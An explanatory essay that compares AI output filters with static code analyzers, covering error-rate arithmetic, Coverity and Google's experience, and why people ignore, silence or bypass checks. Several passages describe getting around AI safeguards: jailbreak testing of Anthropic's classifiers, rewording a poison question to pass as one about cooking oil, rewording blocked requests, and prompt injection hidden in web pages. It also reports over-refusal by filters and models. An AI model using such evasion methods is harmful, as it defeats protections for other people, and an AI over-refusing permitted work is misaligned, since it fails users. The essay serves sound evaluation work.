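# Why Users Ignore or Get Around Safety Filters on AI Outputs: Lessons from Code Analyzers

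## How output filters and code analyzers work, and how their errors are counted

Many companies that offer AI models put a separate check, called an output filter, between the model and its users. The filter reads the model's answer, and often the user's request too, and blocks, flags or reroutes whatever it scores as unsafe. Rerouting usually means a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Software developers have used a similar check for more than twenty years, the static analyzer, which examines source code without running it and reports likely faults. Developers often ignore those reports or switch them off, and researchers and software companies have put a good deal of work into finding out why. Their findings may help predict how people will respond to AI filters, although the two kinds of check differ in important ways.

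### A warning about code

Pylint, a free analyzer for the programming language Python, has a check for one well-known trap. Here is a function that adds an item to a shopping basket:

```python
def add_item(item, basket=[]):
    basket.append(item)
    return basket
```

Pylint prints the warning "Dangerous default value [] as argument" when a Python function uses an empty list as an argument's default value. Suppose a function adds an item to a customer's basket and uses an empty list if the call supplies no basket. Python creates that list once, when it defines the function, and all such calls share it, although the code looks as if each call starts with an empty one. If the function adds an apple for one customer and then a pear for the next, the second customer's basket holds both. *dangerous-default-value / W0102*, Pylint's help page for this warning, recommends setting the default to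 "None" and creating a new list inside the function.

A developer who gets this warning can fix the code, ignore the warning or silence it. Fixing the code is not always right, because some programmers share a default list between calls on purpose, to store earlier results, and the analyzer cannot detect their intentions.

Most checks of this kind are simple rules about patterns, but they can catch serious faults. In 2014 a duplicated line in Apple's OS X, "goto fail", made the system skip a signature check and accept invalid security certificates. The engineer David Malcolm, writing for Red Hat (2016), described a new warning that would have flagged the line. The rule looks for an "if" or a loop that governs a single statement without braces. If the next statement has the same indentation, a reader will probably think that the condition governs both, so the compiler (the program that turns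 source code into a runnable program) prints a warning. Malcolm's team spent a fair amount of time on exceptions so that the rule would not flag indentation that was ugly but not misleading. Such work reduces false alarms, but Umann and Porkoláb point out in *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* that no analyzer can eliminate all false alarms and all misses, even in theory.

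### A filter on a chatbot

In 2024, when people asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, "Who is David Mayer?", it began to answer, then stopped, erased the text and showed an error message. According to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The model had already begun to reply, so a check outside the model had cut off the answer, rather than the model refusing to give one.

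That check used a list of names, which makes it a word-matching filter. Companies that build on other firms' models can buy the same kind of filter. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one from Amazon's cloud division that blocks exact words and phrases in prompts and responses, including profanity and the names of competitors' products. Word matching is predictable and takes little computing power, but its results don't depend on what the surrounding sentence means.

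A classifier is a trained model that sorts content into categories such as allowed and blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that the AI company Anthropic built to guard its model Claude. The team first wrote plain-language rules for what to permit (explaining high-school chemistry, say) and what to restrict (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model then produced thousands of example requests and answers of both kinds, and the team trained the classifiers on these. One classifier checks the request, and the other estimates, after each new word or part of a word in the answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The designers choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones.

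Trained refusals involve no separate component. Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, and if it declines a harmless one, that is an over-refusal. A user may find it hard to tell an over-refusal from a filter's block, but trained refusals and filters can perform differently. Sharma and colleagues tested both on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 14% of the attacks with trained refusals alone and over 95% with the classifiers added. The attacks all sought chemical-weapons information, and the team kept only those that worked on a model without refusal training, so the 14% can't be generalized beyond hard cases on one 2024 model.

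### Advising and blocking

Most code analyzers warn developers without blocking their code, whereas output filters more often block the output. At Google, for example, developers can ignore the analyzer warnings that appear beside their code during review, though the company can also set a check to block code from entering its codebase.

The firms that sell filters offer an advisory setting. Microsoft runs classifiers on the user's input and the model's output, and for AI agents also on the calls they make to other software and the responses they get. For models, its customers can choose between "Annotate" and "Annotate and block". AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar "detect" mode, in which the filter records what it would have flagged but takes no action, so that customers can check for false alarms before they turn on blocking.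 In both products, the company that builds the application receives the results, and its users see them only if the company passes them on. ChatGPT for a time warned users when they had strayed into sensitive topics, but OpenAI removed these warnings in early 2025, as heise online's *Model Specs* reported. Chatbots have therefore made little use of notices that users can read and disregard, which are the nearest equivalent of an analyzer's warnings.

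### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how well a check performs. The base rate, b, is the share of all items checked that are harmful or faulty. Recall, r, is the share of harmful items that the check flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

The first three determine the fourth. Out of all items, a share br is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

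precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.4%.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |

The filter classifies more than 99% of requests correctly, but only 95 of its 4,095 flags are correct, a precision of about 2.3%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 95,000. Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, discusses the fallacy in an appendix. It guards against the fallacy by using the same formula to compute precision at a stated base rate, instead of measuring it on a test set with far more bad cases than real traffic.

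The same arithmetic is shorter when written as odds. Before the check runs, the odds that a request is harmful are b to 1 − b, and a flag multiplies those odds by r/f, the likelihood ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses this ratio to examine how strong a test for rare violence must be before its flags are right at least half the time. One of its cases is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In a Florida county where the base rate was 17.3%, COMPAS had an estimated ratio of 4.3, which gives a precision of about 47%. The invented filter is a much stronger test, with a ratio of about 237, but its flags are right only one time in 43, entirely because its base rate is so much lower.

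*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works a similar example for defences against deception by AI-generated audio and video. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through has a precision of 47.6% when 1 interaction in 100 is an attack. If attacks are ten times rarer, its precision by the formula is about 8%, and restoring the earlier precision would require cutting its error rate on harmless interactions from 1% to 0.1%. The paper also suggests running the check only where an attack is more likely or would be more harmful, such as on a request to move money, which raises the base rate of attacks among the interactions checked.

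A two-stage filter has the same effect. Suppose a first check that needs little compute forwards nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in the invented example and 1% of the harmless ones. The second check then faces about 10,000 harmless requests instead of a million, and the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If the second check is as accurate as the original filter and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about 70% of its flags are correct. Real mistakes overlap, so 70% is optimistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system. Its first stage examines the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute. This stage can flag harmless exchanges fairly often because it refuses nothing itself and only sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused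 0.05% of harmless queries. With the invented base rate and recall, that would mean a precision of about 16%.

Published error rates may use a different definition or come from too small a sample. Writers on code analysis often use "false positive rate" for the share of *warnings* that are wrong, which is one minus precision. A 10% rate in that sense is good for an analyzer, but a filter with a 10% rate in the sense used here would block one in ten harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and Anthropic noted that the rise was not statistically significant. A sample of that size cannot show whether a filter meets a standard like 1 in 95,000, because it would probably contain no false positives even if the rate were ten times higher.

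### What an honest user sees

The precision that developers accept from code analyzers, say 90%, can't be applied directly to filters as a target. Nearly every developer writes some bugs, so each developer sees both true and false warnings and over time gets a fair idea of the analyzer's precision. A person who never asks a chatbot for anything harmful has a personal base rate of zero. When b = 0 in the formula, precision is also zero, whatever the values of r and f. Every block this person sees is therefore a mistake, even if 90% of the filter's blocks across all users are correct.

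Precision can also improve without helping honest users. Suppose more attackers use the invented chatbot, until 1 request in 10 is harmful. The filter's precision rises from 2.3% to about 96%, but it blocks honest users exactly as often as before.

Users notice how often they are blocked, which depends on f and on how much they use the product. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day would meet a false block every five days or so at a rate of 0.4%, every 40 days at 0.05%, and about once in five years at 1 in 95,000. These are averages, and some users meet more false blocks than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, as one would expect from a filter against chemical weapons. A chemistry student may be blocked often enough to form a low opinion of the filter, even if a novelist using the same service never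 notices it.

Precision is still useful to the company that runs the filter. If employees read every flagged conversation, or if a flag can make someone lose their account, it matters a lot whether 2% or 90% of flags are right. But the false positive rate among people like them is a better measure for judging what users will put up with. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) takes a similar view, defining a filter's "usability loss" by the probability that it rejects harmless content and the delay it adds.

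### How far the comparison goes

Analyzers and filters are worth comparing because they share three features. Both repeatedly raise alarms to the same people, who learn from earlier alarms how seriously to take later ones. Both also interrupt people's work. An analyzer's warning takes time to read, and Google's engineers add that fixing one can introduce a new bug into working code. A filter's block leaves the user without an answer and may lead to several attempts at rewording. Even a filter that blocks nothing slows the product down, by 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point it checks, according to Microsoft. Finally, both tools come with ways to stop them.

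The comparison between analyzers and filters is weakest on who benefits. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an article by engineers at the company, holds that an analyzer succeeds only if developers "feel they benefit from and enjoy using it". Developers can benefit because a correct warning saves them from a bug in their own code, and a few good catches may make them more patient with false alarms. A correct block on a chatbot protects other people and leaves the user who wanted the harmful answer worse off. Honest users see only the mistaken blocks, so nothing offsets their annoyance. Users are therefore likely to be less patient than developers at the same error rate. Some filters are exceptions because they protect the same user whose work they interrupt, such as those that look for instructions a third party has hidden in a web page or document to hijack the user's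 AI agent.

A second difference is that filters face adversaries. Developers seldom write bugs in the hope that the analyzer will miss them, so its makers can drop a noisy check and accept that some faults will get through. Most developers would prefer that. In a survey of Microsoft developers that Umann and Porkoláb review, "too many false positives" ranked third among the complaints about analyzers, while "misses too many issues" ranked second to last. Users of security analyzers seem to lean the other way, since those who changed the settings switched checks on more often than off. Filter makers have less freedom to drop checks, because people look for whatever the filter misses. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten forbidden questions. One of the more successful methods was to reword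 a question about a poison until it sounded like one about cooking oil. Nobody got full answers to all ten, but the early version achieved that robustness by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. Recall figures also go out of date sooner for a filter than for an analyzer, because they cover the attacks that the testers had thought of.

A false positive does more harm when a check blocks output than when it only warns. A developer who thinks a warning is wrong can move on after perhaps a minute, while a blocked user has no answer and cannot simply overrule the filter. This is a reason to set a stricter limit on false positives for blocking checks than for advisory ones.

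### Ignoring, silencing and going elsewhere

People who have lost patience with a check can ignore it, silence it or go elsewhere. Ignoring it takes the least effort but is possible only when the check advises rather than blocks. Developers scroll past warnings, and a person whose AI agent asks permission before each action can approve the requests without reading them. The check still runs and produces output, so it can seem more effective than it is.

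Silencing a warning takes a little more effort and may be legitimate. Error Prone's *CheckReturnValue*, a help page for a Java analyzer, covers code that calls a function and throws the result away. A developer who does this on purpose can add a suppression, an instruction that tells the analyzer not to warn at that spot, or can store the result in a variable whose name begins with "unused", which satisfies the rule without changing what the program does. Filters can also be turned off or worked around. A business that builds on Microsoft's models can apply for permission to turn off the main content filters. An ordinary user can't turn them off but can reword a request until it gets through, and an honest chemist and an attacker may do this in much the same way.

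Users who go elsewhere avoid the check by leaving the product that includes it. A developer can stop using an analyzer without changing programming language or code, but a chatbot user usually has to switch models. The new model may be a competitor's or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the original company's filter. This response is also the hardest to count. A suppression comment stays in the code, where anyone can search for it, but when a user leaves, the company's records show only that the requests stopped.

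## Coverity: how false alarms cost a code analyzer its users' trust

Coverity is a commercial static analyzer that grew out of academic research and went on sale in 2002. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had licensed it, and its makers had watched many of them decide whether to believe its warnings. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reports that when more than 30% of warnings are false, developers can easily start to ignore the analyzer and miss real bugs among the false ones. Each checker in the analyzer looks for one kind of fault, and the company aimed to keep false warnings below 20% for its "stable" checkers.

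Both figures are the share of warnings that are false, so they correspond to a precision of 70% and 80%. They are a vendor's rules of thumb, and nobody tested them by giving some teams a noisier version of Coverity than others and seeing when they stopped reading the warnings. Bessey and colleagues also point out the problem with drawing lessons from a single product.

They describe the loss of trust as a vicious cycle. Developers who distrust the analyzer label its more complicated findings false, and each finding labelled false lowers their trust further. Correct warnings can start the cycle too, because people tend to call a warning false when they don't understand it, and doing so once makes it easier to do again. At one sales meeting, a programmer insisted that the language standard allows writing one place past the end of an array, a classic memory bug. After a heated argument, the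 programmer proposed agreeing to disagree. Such mistakes persist because Coverity stores each label and reapplies it on later runs. The company at first expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but this cycle led it to give up that hope.

Coverity therefore dropped some checkers that worked. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, because they were hard to explain to many users, though not too difficult to find. Meanwhile the analysis that removes false warnings grew far more sophisticated than in the research version, since users never see it and don't need it explained. Bessey and colleagues also found that silly false warnings do more damage than others, because they make the whole analyzer look stupid and embarrass the employee who persuaded the company to buy it.

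Records from the Linux project partly support this account. In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, Guo and Engler (2009) studied 2,125 Coverity warnings from 2006 and 2007, of which developers had examined and classified 61%. (Engler also co-wrote the Coverity article.) Developers tended to examine fewer warnings from checkers with more false positives, a rank correlation of −0.49. For the two checkers with the worst records, the share examined fell from 72% in the first scan to 37% and 41% in later scans. Developers also examined 67% of new warnings in files where they had confirmed a real bug in the previous scan, compared with 56% in files where they had marked a warning false.

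These are correlations, and false alarms can't be the whole explanation. Some checkers with many false positives also required developers to read more code to judge a warning. Attention to the checker with the second-lowest rate of false positives also fell, from 65% to 48%.

### When a warning is worth checking

A developer who checks a warning spends time for an uncertain return. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, B the benefit of catching a real fault and C the cost of checking. On average, checking gains pB and costs C, so it pays if

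pB > C, or p > C/B

Suppose checking a warning takes 10 minutes, and catching a real fault now saves 50 minutes of debugging later. Checking warnings then saves time overall only if more than 20% of them (10/50) are real. If 30% are real, checking ten takes 100 minutes and saves 150. If only 10% are real, the same 100 minutes of checking saves 50, and a sensible developer ignores the analyzer even though it finds bugs. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) similarly argues that users who reject computer security advice are behaving rationally, because following the advice is generally a greater burden than the attacks it would prevent.

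The 20% in this example is a precision, so checking would remain worthwhile with up to 80% of the warnings false. Coverity's customers gave up much sooner. If a 10-minute check stops being worthwhile when precision falls to 70%, catching a real fault can be worth only about 14 minutes. Some developers may well value it that little. When Coverity found serious memory errors during trials, customers sometimes shrugged and said, "Oh, it'll crash. We'll get a call." But C may also include the annoyance of an interruption, and developers act on a guess about p that can be far too low.

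The threshold depends on how long a warning takes to check and how much the developer gains if it is worth acting on. According to *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022), the owner of a piece of code can dismiss an irrelevant warning quickly, while people who don't know the code may need longer. If the check in the example took one minute, the threshold would drop to 2%, and if it took half an hour, the threshold would rise to 60%. The same paper puts false positives at very roughly 20% of warnings, and adds that they are usually outnumbered by correct warnings of little interest, such as those about code that nobody cares about. These also count as failures in the developer's decision, so p is the chance that a warning is worth acting on, not just the chance that it is correct.

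### The first few warnings

New users don't know an analyzer's precision and have to estimate it from the warnings they check. Bessey and colleagues found that the first warnings matter disproportionately. If the first few are false (they tentatively suggest three), people tend to dismiss the whole product.

A simple model shows why early mistakes weigh so much. Suppose a developer starts with no idea of the precision and treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The expected precision is then 50%. After n checked warnings, of which t were real, Bayes' rule gives

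expected precision = (t + 1) / (n + 2)

One false warning lowers the estimate to 33%, two lower it to 25%, and three lower it to 20%, the threshold in the example above. A fourth lowers it to 17%, and the developer stops checking warnings. The estimate then stays at 17% even if every later warning is correct, because the developer gathers no more evidence.

An experienced user reacts much less to false warnings. Someone who has checked 20 warnings and found 16 of them real expects 77% of future warnings to be real, and three false ones in a row lower that only to 68%.

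An analyzer's first few warnings can all be false by chance. If 20% of its warnings are false and the mistakes are independent, 1 new user in 125 will find that the first three are all false. At 30%, it is 1 in 37. Real mistakes are probably less independent, because an analyzer that misreads one programmer's habit may repeat the error wherever that habit appears. In Coverity's sales trials, the engineers ran the analyzer on millions of lines of unfamiliar code and presented the results within hours, with no time to pick out the good ones. Guo and Engler suggest showing new users the easiest warnings first.

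### What developers say, and what they do

Interviews and surveys show that false positives put developers off, but also that much depends on how warnings are presented. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, of whom 16 were professionals at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought analyzers were worth using, but 14 complained about the output, including the number of false positives and how the results were displayed, and 17 had trouble adjusting the analyzer to their needs. The most common complaint, from 19 developers, was that warnings didn't explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. One developer found the messages from some Python add-ons so unhelpful that "I tend to ignore them". Several thought false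 positives would be less of a burden if the output were easier to work through.

Twenty people can't represent all developers, and everyone in the group had already used an analyzer, so the study missed those who never tried one. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, reached more people. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 replied. One question asked for the largest share of false results that they would tolerate:

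| False share of results | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

By these answers, an analyzer that only just met Coverity's 20% target would satisfy about a quarter of developers. Google's stricter limit of 10% would satisfy between 47% and 90%.

Developers may tolerate more or fewer false alarms at work than they say they would in a survey, and other answers in the same survey suggest more patience. The developers split almost evenly, 49.3% to 50.7%, between preferring fewer false positives and preferring fewer missed bugs. Only 9% had used an analyzer and then stopped, mainly because their team no longer required it, they had moved to a team without one, or they couldn't find one that suited them. False alarms may more often lead people to ignore an analyzer that stays switched on. One respondent wrote that "so many people ignore" their team's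 analyzer because of false alarms.

Christakis and Bird also asked developers when they would be most willing to deal with false positives. Given two options, 55% chose warnings that are easy to recognize as false over warnings about critical code. In terms of the threshold, a small majority cared more about a low C than a high B.

*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) examined what developers did with 39,495 Coverity warnings in five open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox, that had used the analyzer for at least five years. Developers fixed between 27.4% and 49.5% of the warnings, depending on the project, with a median of 36.7%. A fix typically changed only about four lines in the affected file, but the median time before a fix ranged from 36 to 245 days, depending on the project.

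The other 63% were not necessarily false. In four of the projects, developers marked only 2.5% to 7.4% of warnings as false positives. Many of the rest stayed open or disappeared for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. The fix rate is an estimate, because Imtiaz and colleagues counted a warning as fixed if it disappeared when someone changed the same file, and that change may have had another purpose.

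Coverity rates each warning's impact as high, medium or low, but in four of the five projects studied, developers fixed high-impact warnings no faster than others. In three projects, they fixed warnings faster when they had confirmed them as bugs themselves. The developers seem to have relied on their own judgement of urgency and given little weight to the analyzer's.

### Teams that accept many false alarms

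The fifth project in that study, the virtualization software oVirt, is evidence against a 30% limit. Its developers marked 44% of all warnings as false positives, yet they used Coverity for more than five years and classified a larger share of its warnings than the developers of any other project in the study.

The programmer Robert O'Callahan noticed similar patience elsewhere. As a graduate student he had learned that nobody would use an analyzer with many false positives, but in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (2017) he described developers in various projects who worked through masses of false warnings in case a few were real. He wasn't sure what had changed, but guessed that people had come to value the subtle bugs that analyzers catch. Fear of missed bugs is probably strongest in security work. Ami and Moran (2023) took the title of their study of security analyzers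 from a remark about a missed bug: *False negative -- that one is going to kill you*. Even there, *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) found complaints about false alarms in more than two-thirds of the papers it reviewed, nearly twice as many as for the next problem, poor output.

The Chinese technology company Tencent accepts more false alarms than any team described so far. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 warnings from its advertising software and found that 76% were false. The share was above 90% when they included records they had to discard. Tencent prefers false alarms to missed bugs. Its developers review every warning, and a second person rechecks each one they judge false. Each round takes about 10 minutes, according to interviews with five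 employees.

If 90% of warnings are false, developers would therefore spend 190 minutes on ten warnings (10 on the real one and 20 on each of the nine others) to find one bug. By the threshold rule, this makes sense only if catching that bug is worth more than three hours of work. A serious fault in a large commercial system could easily be worth that. But Tencent's developers are following company procedure, so their diligence doesn't show that they trust the analyzer.

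Du and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen out the false warnings. One of the better combinations raised the share of warnings that were real bugs from 24% to 83%, but it also discarded 12% of the real bugs. Coverity's makers would probably have accepted that tradeoff, though a team that reviews everything twice to avoid missing anything might not.

### What this predicts for AI filters

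If people treat AI filters as they treat code analyzers, they will come to distrust a filter that is often and visibly wrong, even when it is right. Someone whose first three requests were blocked by mistake will probably assume the fourth block is a mistake too, and reword the request without considering whether the filter was right. This matters most for filters that protect their own users. A person who has dismissed several false alarms about hidden instructions in web pages may dismiss a real one, and let an attacker take over their AI agent.

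Anyone could see that ChatGPT had no good reason to erase the name David Mayer, and such a visible mistake probably harms a filter's reputation more than a doubtful decision about a chemistry question. Filters that block without giving a reason also risk the fate of Coverity's concurrency checkers, because users are likely to mistake a correct block they can't understand for another false alarm.

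A company could test the prediction by comparing how often users heed correct flags after seeing different numbers of false ones. If users who have seen many false flags heed correct ones just as often as everyone else, the prediction is wrong. The Tencent and oVirt cases suggest that it is most likely to fail among people who expect a missed threat to seriously harm them, or whose employer requires them to look at every flag.

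## Google: from ignored warnings to compiler errors

Google's engineers also tried Coverity, along with several other analyzers, but by 2015 the company had largely stopped using them. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to false positives, a poor fit with the way developers worked, and trouble handling the size of Google's codebase. FindBugs, a free analyzer for Java created by William Pugh and David Hovemeyer, got furthest. It looks for simple patterns that nearly always mean a mistake, such as a function that does nothing but call itself until the program crashes. Google found and fixed more than 70 such functions.

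### Three attempts with FindBugs

From 2006, FindBugs ran every night over Google's Java code and stored its warnings in a database that engineers could browse on a web page. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the page because it was outside their usual work. The page also mixed old warnings with new ones. The first database couldn't match warnings across versions of a file, so an engineer might look into a warning and find that someone had already fixed the fault. Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues judged in *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (2008) that these stale warnings put developers off more than false positives did.

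Two Google engineers then spent half their time reading warnings and filing the significant ones as bug reports. In six months they reviewed several thousand warnings and filed more than 1,000 reports. They learned to start with the kinds of warning that developers had most often fixed before. But filing a report was often more work than fixing the code, and the engineers couldn't have kept up as Google grew.

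The third attempt put FindBugs warnings where developers were already looking, as comments in the code review tool. At Google, a second developer reviews every change before it enters the codebase. Developers could hide false positives and set a minimum confidence level for the warnings they saw. Ayewah and colleagues were optimistic about this approach in 2008. They reported that more than 200 people had confirmed or suppressed thousands of warnings in six months, and they called the ranking and suppression features crucial to keeping people's attention.

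Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced the review tool. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, developers had lost confidence because too many warnings weren't worth acting on. The personal settings also caused problems, because two people working on the same code could see different warnings, and one might add back faults the other was removing. In 2014, only 35 Google developers ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them ran it only once.

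### The Fixit week

In May 2009 hundreds of Google engineers took part in a "Fixit", a week for working through FindBugs warnings.

| | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by FindBugs | 9,473 | |
| Reviewed by engineers | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Fixed | 640 | 16% |

In over 81% of some 8,000 reviews, the engineer said that the code must or should be fixed, according to Pugh's slides, *PhillyETE 2012 effective findbugs* (2012). (Many warnings had more than one reviewer.) Disagreement with the warnings therefore doesn't explain why the engineers left the rest alone. Pugh also counted more than 1,500 issues that disappeared from the code within several days, so the figure of 640 may be too low, but even 1,500 is well under half of the warnings reviewed.

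Pugh's explanation is that the mistakes were real but weren't causing problems in production. Google's code had already been reviewed and tested, and people had probably noticed and fixed most of the faults that did visible damage. Ayewah and colleagues found much the same in Sun's Java Development Kit, the standard toolkit for Java programmers. Of the 379 warnings that FindBugs rated medium or high priority, only five came from errors in its analysis, but 160 concerned code that could never run or faults with little or no effect. Eliminating the analysis errors would therefore have removed only five of the unneeded warnings.

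### Counting what developers do

Google's engineers therefore changed what they counted as a false alarm. Sadowski and colleagues define an effective false positive as any warning that the developer chooses not to act on, whether or not it is correct. A correct warning counts if the developer misreads it and moves on, but an incorrect one doesn't if the developer makes the change anyway because it improves the code.

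Google gives an example of the second kind. Java's hash tables store values under keys. Their "contains" function searches the values, but programmers often use it when they mean to search the keys, so Google's analyzer flags its use. A developer who did want to search the values hasn't made a mistake, but may still switch to "containsValue", which does the same thing and has a clearer name.

The argument for this definition is that even a correct warning can reduce developers' trust if they think it is a mistake, as Coverity's makers found. The definition is also practical because software can record much of what developers do about a warning, while judging whether it is true requires expert knowledge.

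The share of warnings that are effective false positives depends heavily on what counts as acting on a warning. If only a fix counts, 84% of the warnings reviewed in the Fixit were effective false positives, although the reviewers agreed with most of them.

### When developers dismiss real faults

But developers can be wrong. If they don't understand a warning about a serious security hole and so ignore it, their mistake counts against the analyzer, and the company may remove a check it needs.

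In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people with experience of security analyzers, who generally opposed letting developers decide which warnings are false positives. They thought that developers often don't understand what a vulnerability could lead to, mislabel real faults, and have an interest in calling warnings false. One, who worked on software for law enforcement, described a developer dismissing a warning that "seems familiar, but it may be new" because it resembles something harmless from the past. Another said that their team had once bypassed an analyzer's tests under extreme pressure, because the security team wouldn't otherwise approve the work.

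A third interviewee, who worked on car sensors, put the cost of one missed vulnerability at "a couple of millions". Managers had decided not to run two analyzers on a minor fix in that case, so it isn't evidence that developers misjudge warnings. The researchers found half of the interviewees through professional contacts and don't present the group as typical of developers. The group seems unusually patient, since Ami and colleagues reported that some interviewees found an analyzer practical even with 80% or more false positives.

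Google's engineers partly accept the objection, allowing that people may tolerate far more false positives from an analysis that finds critical security problems. Only specialist teams see the results of some such analyses. These teams search the whole codebase for a problem and check each result, and they can accept lower precision because each real fault is worth more to them. Consistent with this, *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research, describes a study in which developers engaged much more with security warnings in projects where someone was responsible for security.

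Effective false positives probably predict well whether ordinary developers will keep reading warnings. But they are a poor measure of the danger left in the code, because a serious fault that everyone ignores counts the same as a trivial one.

### Errors in the compiler, warnings in code review

While the FindBugs attempts were failing, the team working on Google's C++ compiler found that developers ignored compiler warnings too. The team began to introduce new checks as errors, which stop the program from building until someone fixes the code. Google then built Error Prone to do the same for Java. Its first check caught a mistake in calls to a function that takes a value and a message, and stops the program with that message if the value is missing. If a programmer swaps the two, the function tests the message, which is always there, and never catches a missing value.

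Google can't turn on a new compiler error immediately, because some of its two billion lines of code will already break the rule, and the projects containing that code would stop building. The team first runs the check over the whole codebase on many machines at once and generates a fix for each violation. Another program splits the fixes into small changes that each affect one project, tests them and sends them to the developers who own the code. Once the owners have approved the changes and the old violations are gone, the team turns on the error, and any new violation breaks the build. One such check found 31 places where a calculation meant to combine two numbers always gave zero.

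The owners eventually approve all of these changes, whereas engineers fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed in the Fixit. This suggests that the work of fixing was a large part of why engineers left warnings unfixed, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the team picks faults that a program can repair. Google surveyed developers who had received such a fix, and 57% were happy to get it, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy.

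A check can become a compiler error only if it is easy to understand and fix, concerns correctness rather than style, and produces no effective false positives. The last condition is strict because even rare false positives would interrupt many people. At the time of the Tricorder paper, Google's engineers ran more than 800,000 builds every working day, so an error that wrongly stopped one build in 10,000 would have interrupted someone about 80 times a day.

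A simple check can meet this condition in practice if it fails only on code that nobody writes. Sadowski and colleagues give the example of an analysis that fails on programs with an unusual structure, in a company whose style rules forbid it. Running the check over the whole codebase first is a good way to find out whether such code exists.

Checks that can't meet this standard appear in code review instead, where up to 10% of warnings may be effective false positives. A false warning does less harm there because the author is already waiting for comments, expects to disagree with some of them, and can ignore a bad one without being stuck. Good warnings are harder to ignore, since the reviewer sees them too. Code review also suits some accurate checks that would be a nuisance in the compiler. For example, developers often disable a block of code briefly while debugging, and they don't want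 the build to fail because that code can't run.

In Java and C++, Google shows no compiler warnings at all. A check either stops the build, appears in code review or stays hidden.

One of the engineers picked the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", although they later found that it kept developers satisfied. The limit is half Coverity's 20% target, and it is stricter still because it also counts correct warnings that developers ignore.

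### The "Not useful" button

The platform that shows warnings in code review is called Tricorder. By early 2018 it ran 146 analyzers, most of them written by people outside the Tricorder team, on about 50,000 code changes a day. Every warning has a "Not useful" button. The reviewer can also click "Please fix", and if the analyzer suggests a correction, the author can click to apply it. For each analyzer, the team computes

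not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A)

where N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix". An analyzer that reaches 10% goes on probation, and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, the team may turn it off at once, though it usually works with the author on a repair and has rarely had to remove an analyzer for good. In 2014 the rate for one analyzer, which checked the comments that document Java code, rose sharply after someone introduced a bug. The author traced the bug from the clicks and the complaints, and released a fix about nine weeks later.

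Each day in early 2018, people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times, "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and "Apply fix" about 3,000 times, so "Not useful" made up about 3% of these clicks. Google puts the platform's overall rate of effective false positives at just under 5%.

These figures don't mean that developers acted on 95% of the warnings. The formula leaves out everyone who ignored a warning without clicking anything, even though the definition of an effective false positive includes them. In 2014 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, and people clicked "Please fix" or "Not useful" on fewer than 1% of them. The review tool hid most of the others by default because they were on lines the author hadn't changed, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone saw. The formula also errs in the other direction, because many developers fix a fault in their own editor without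 clicking. Sadowski and colleagues treat the rate as a signal of how annoyed developers are, and it seems reliable enough for that.

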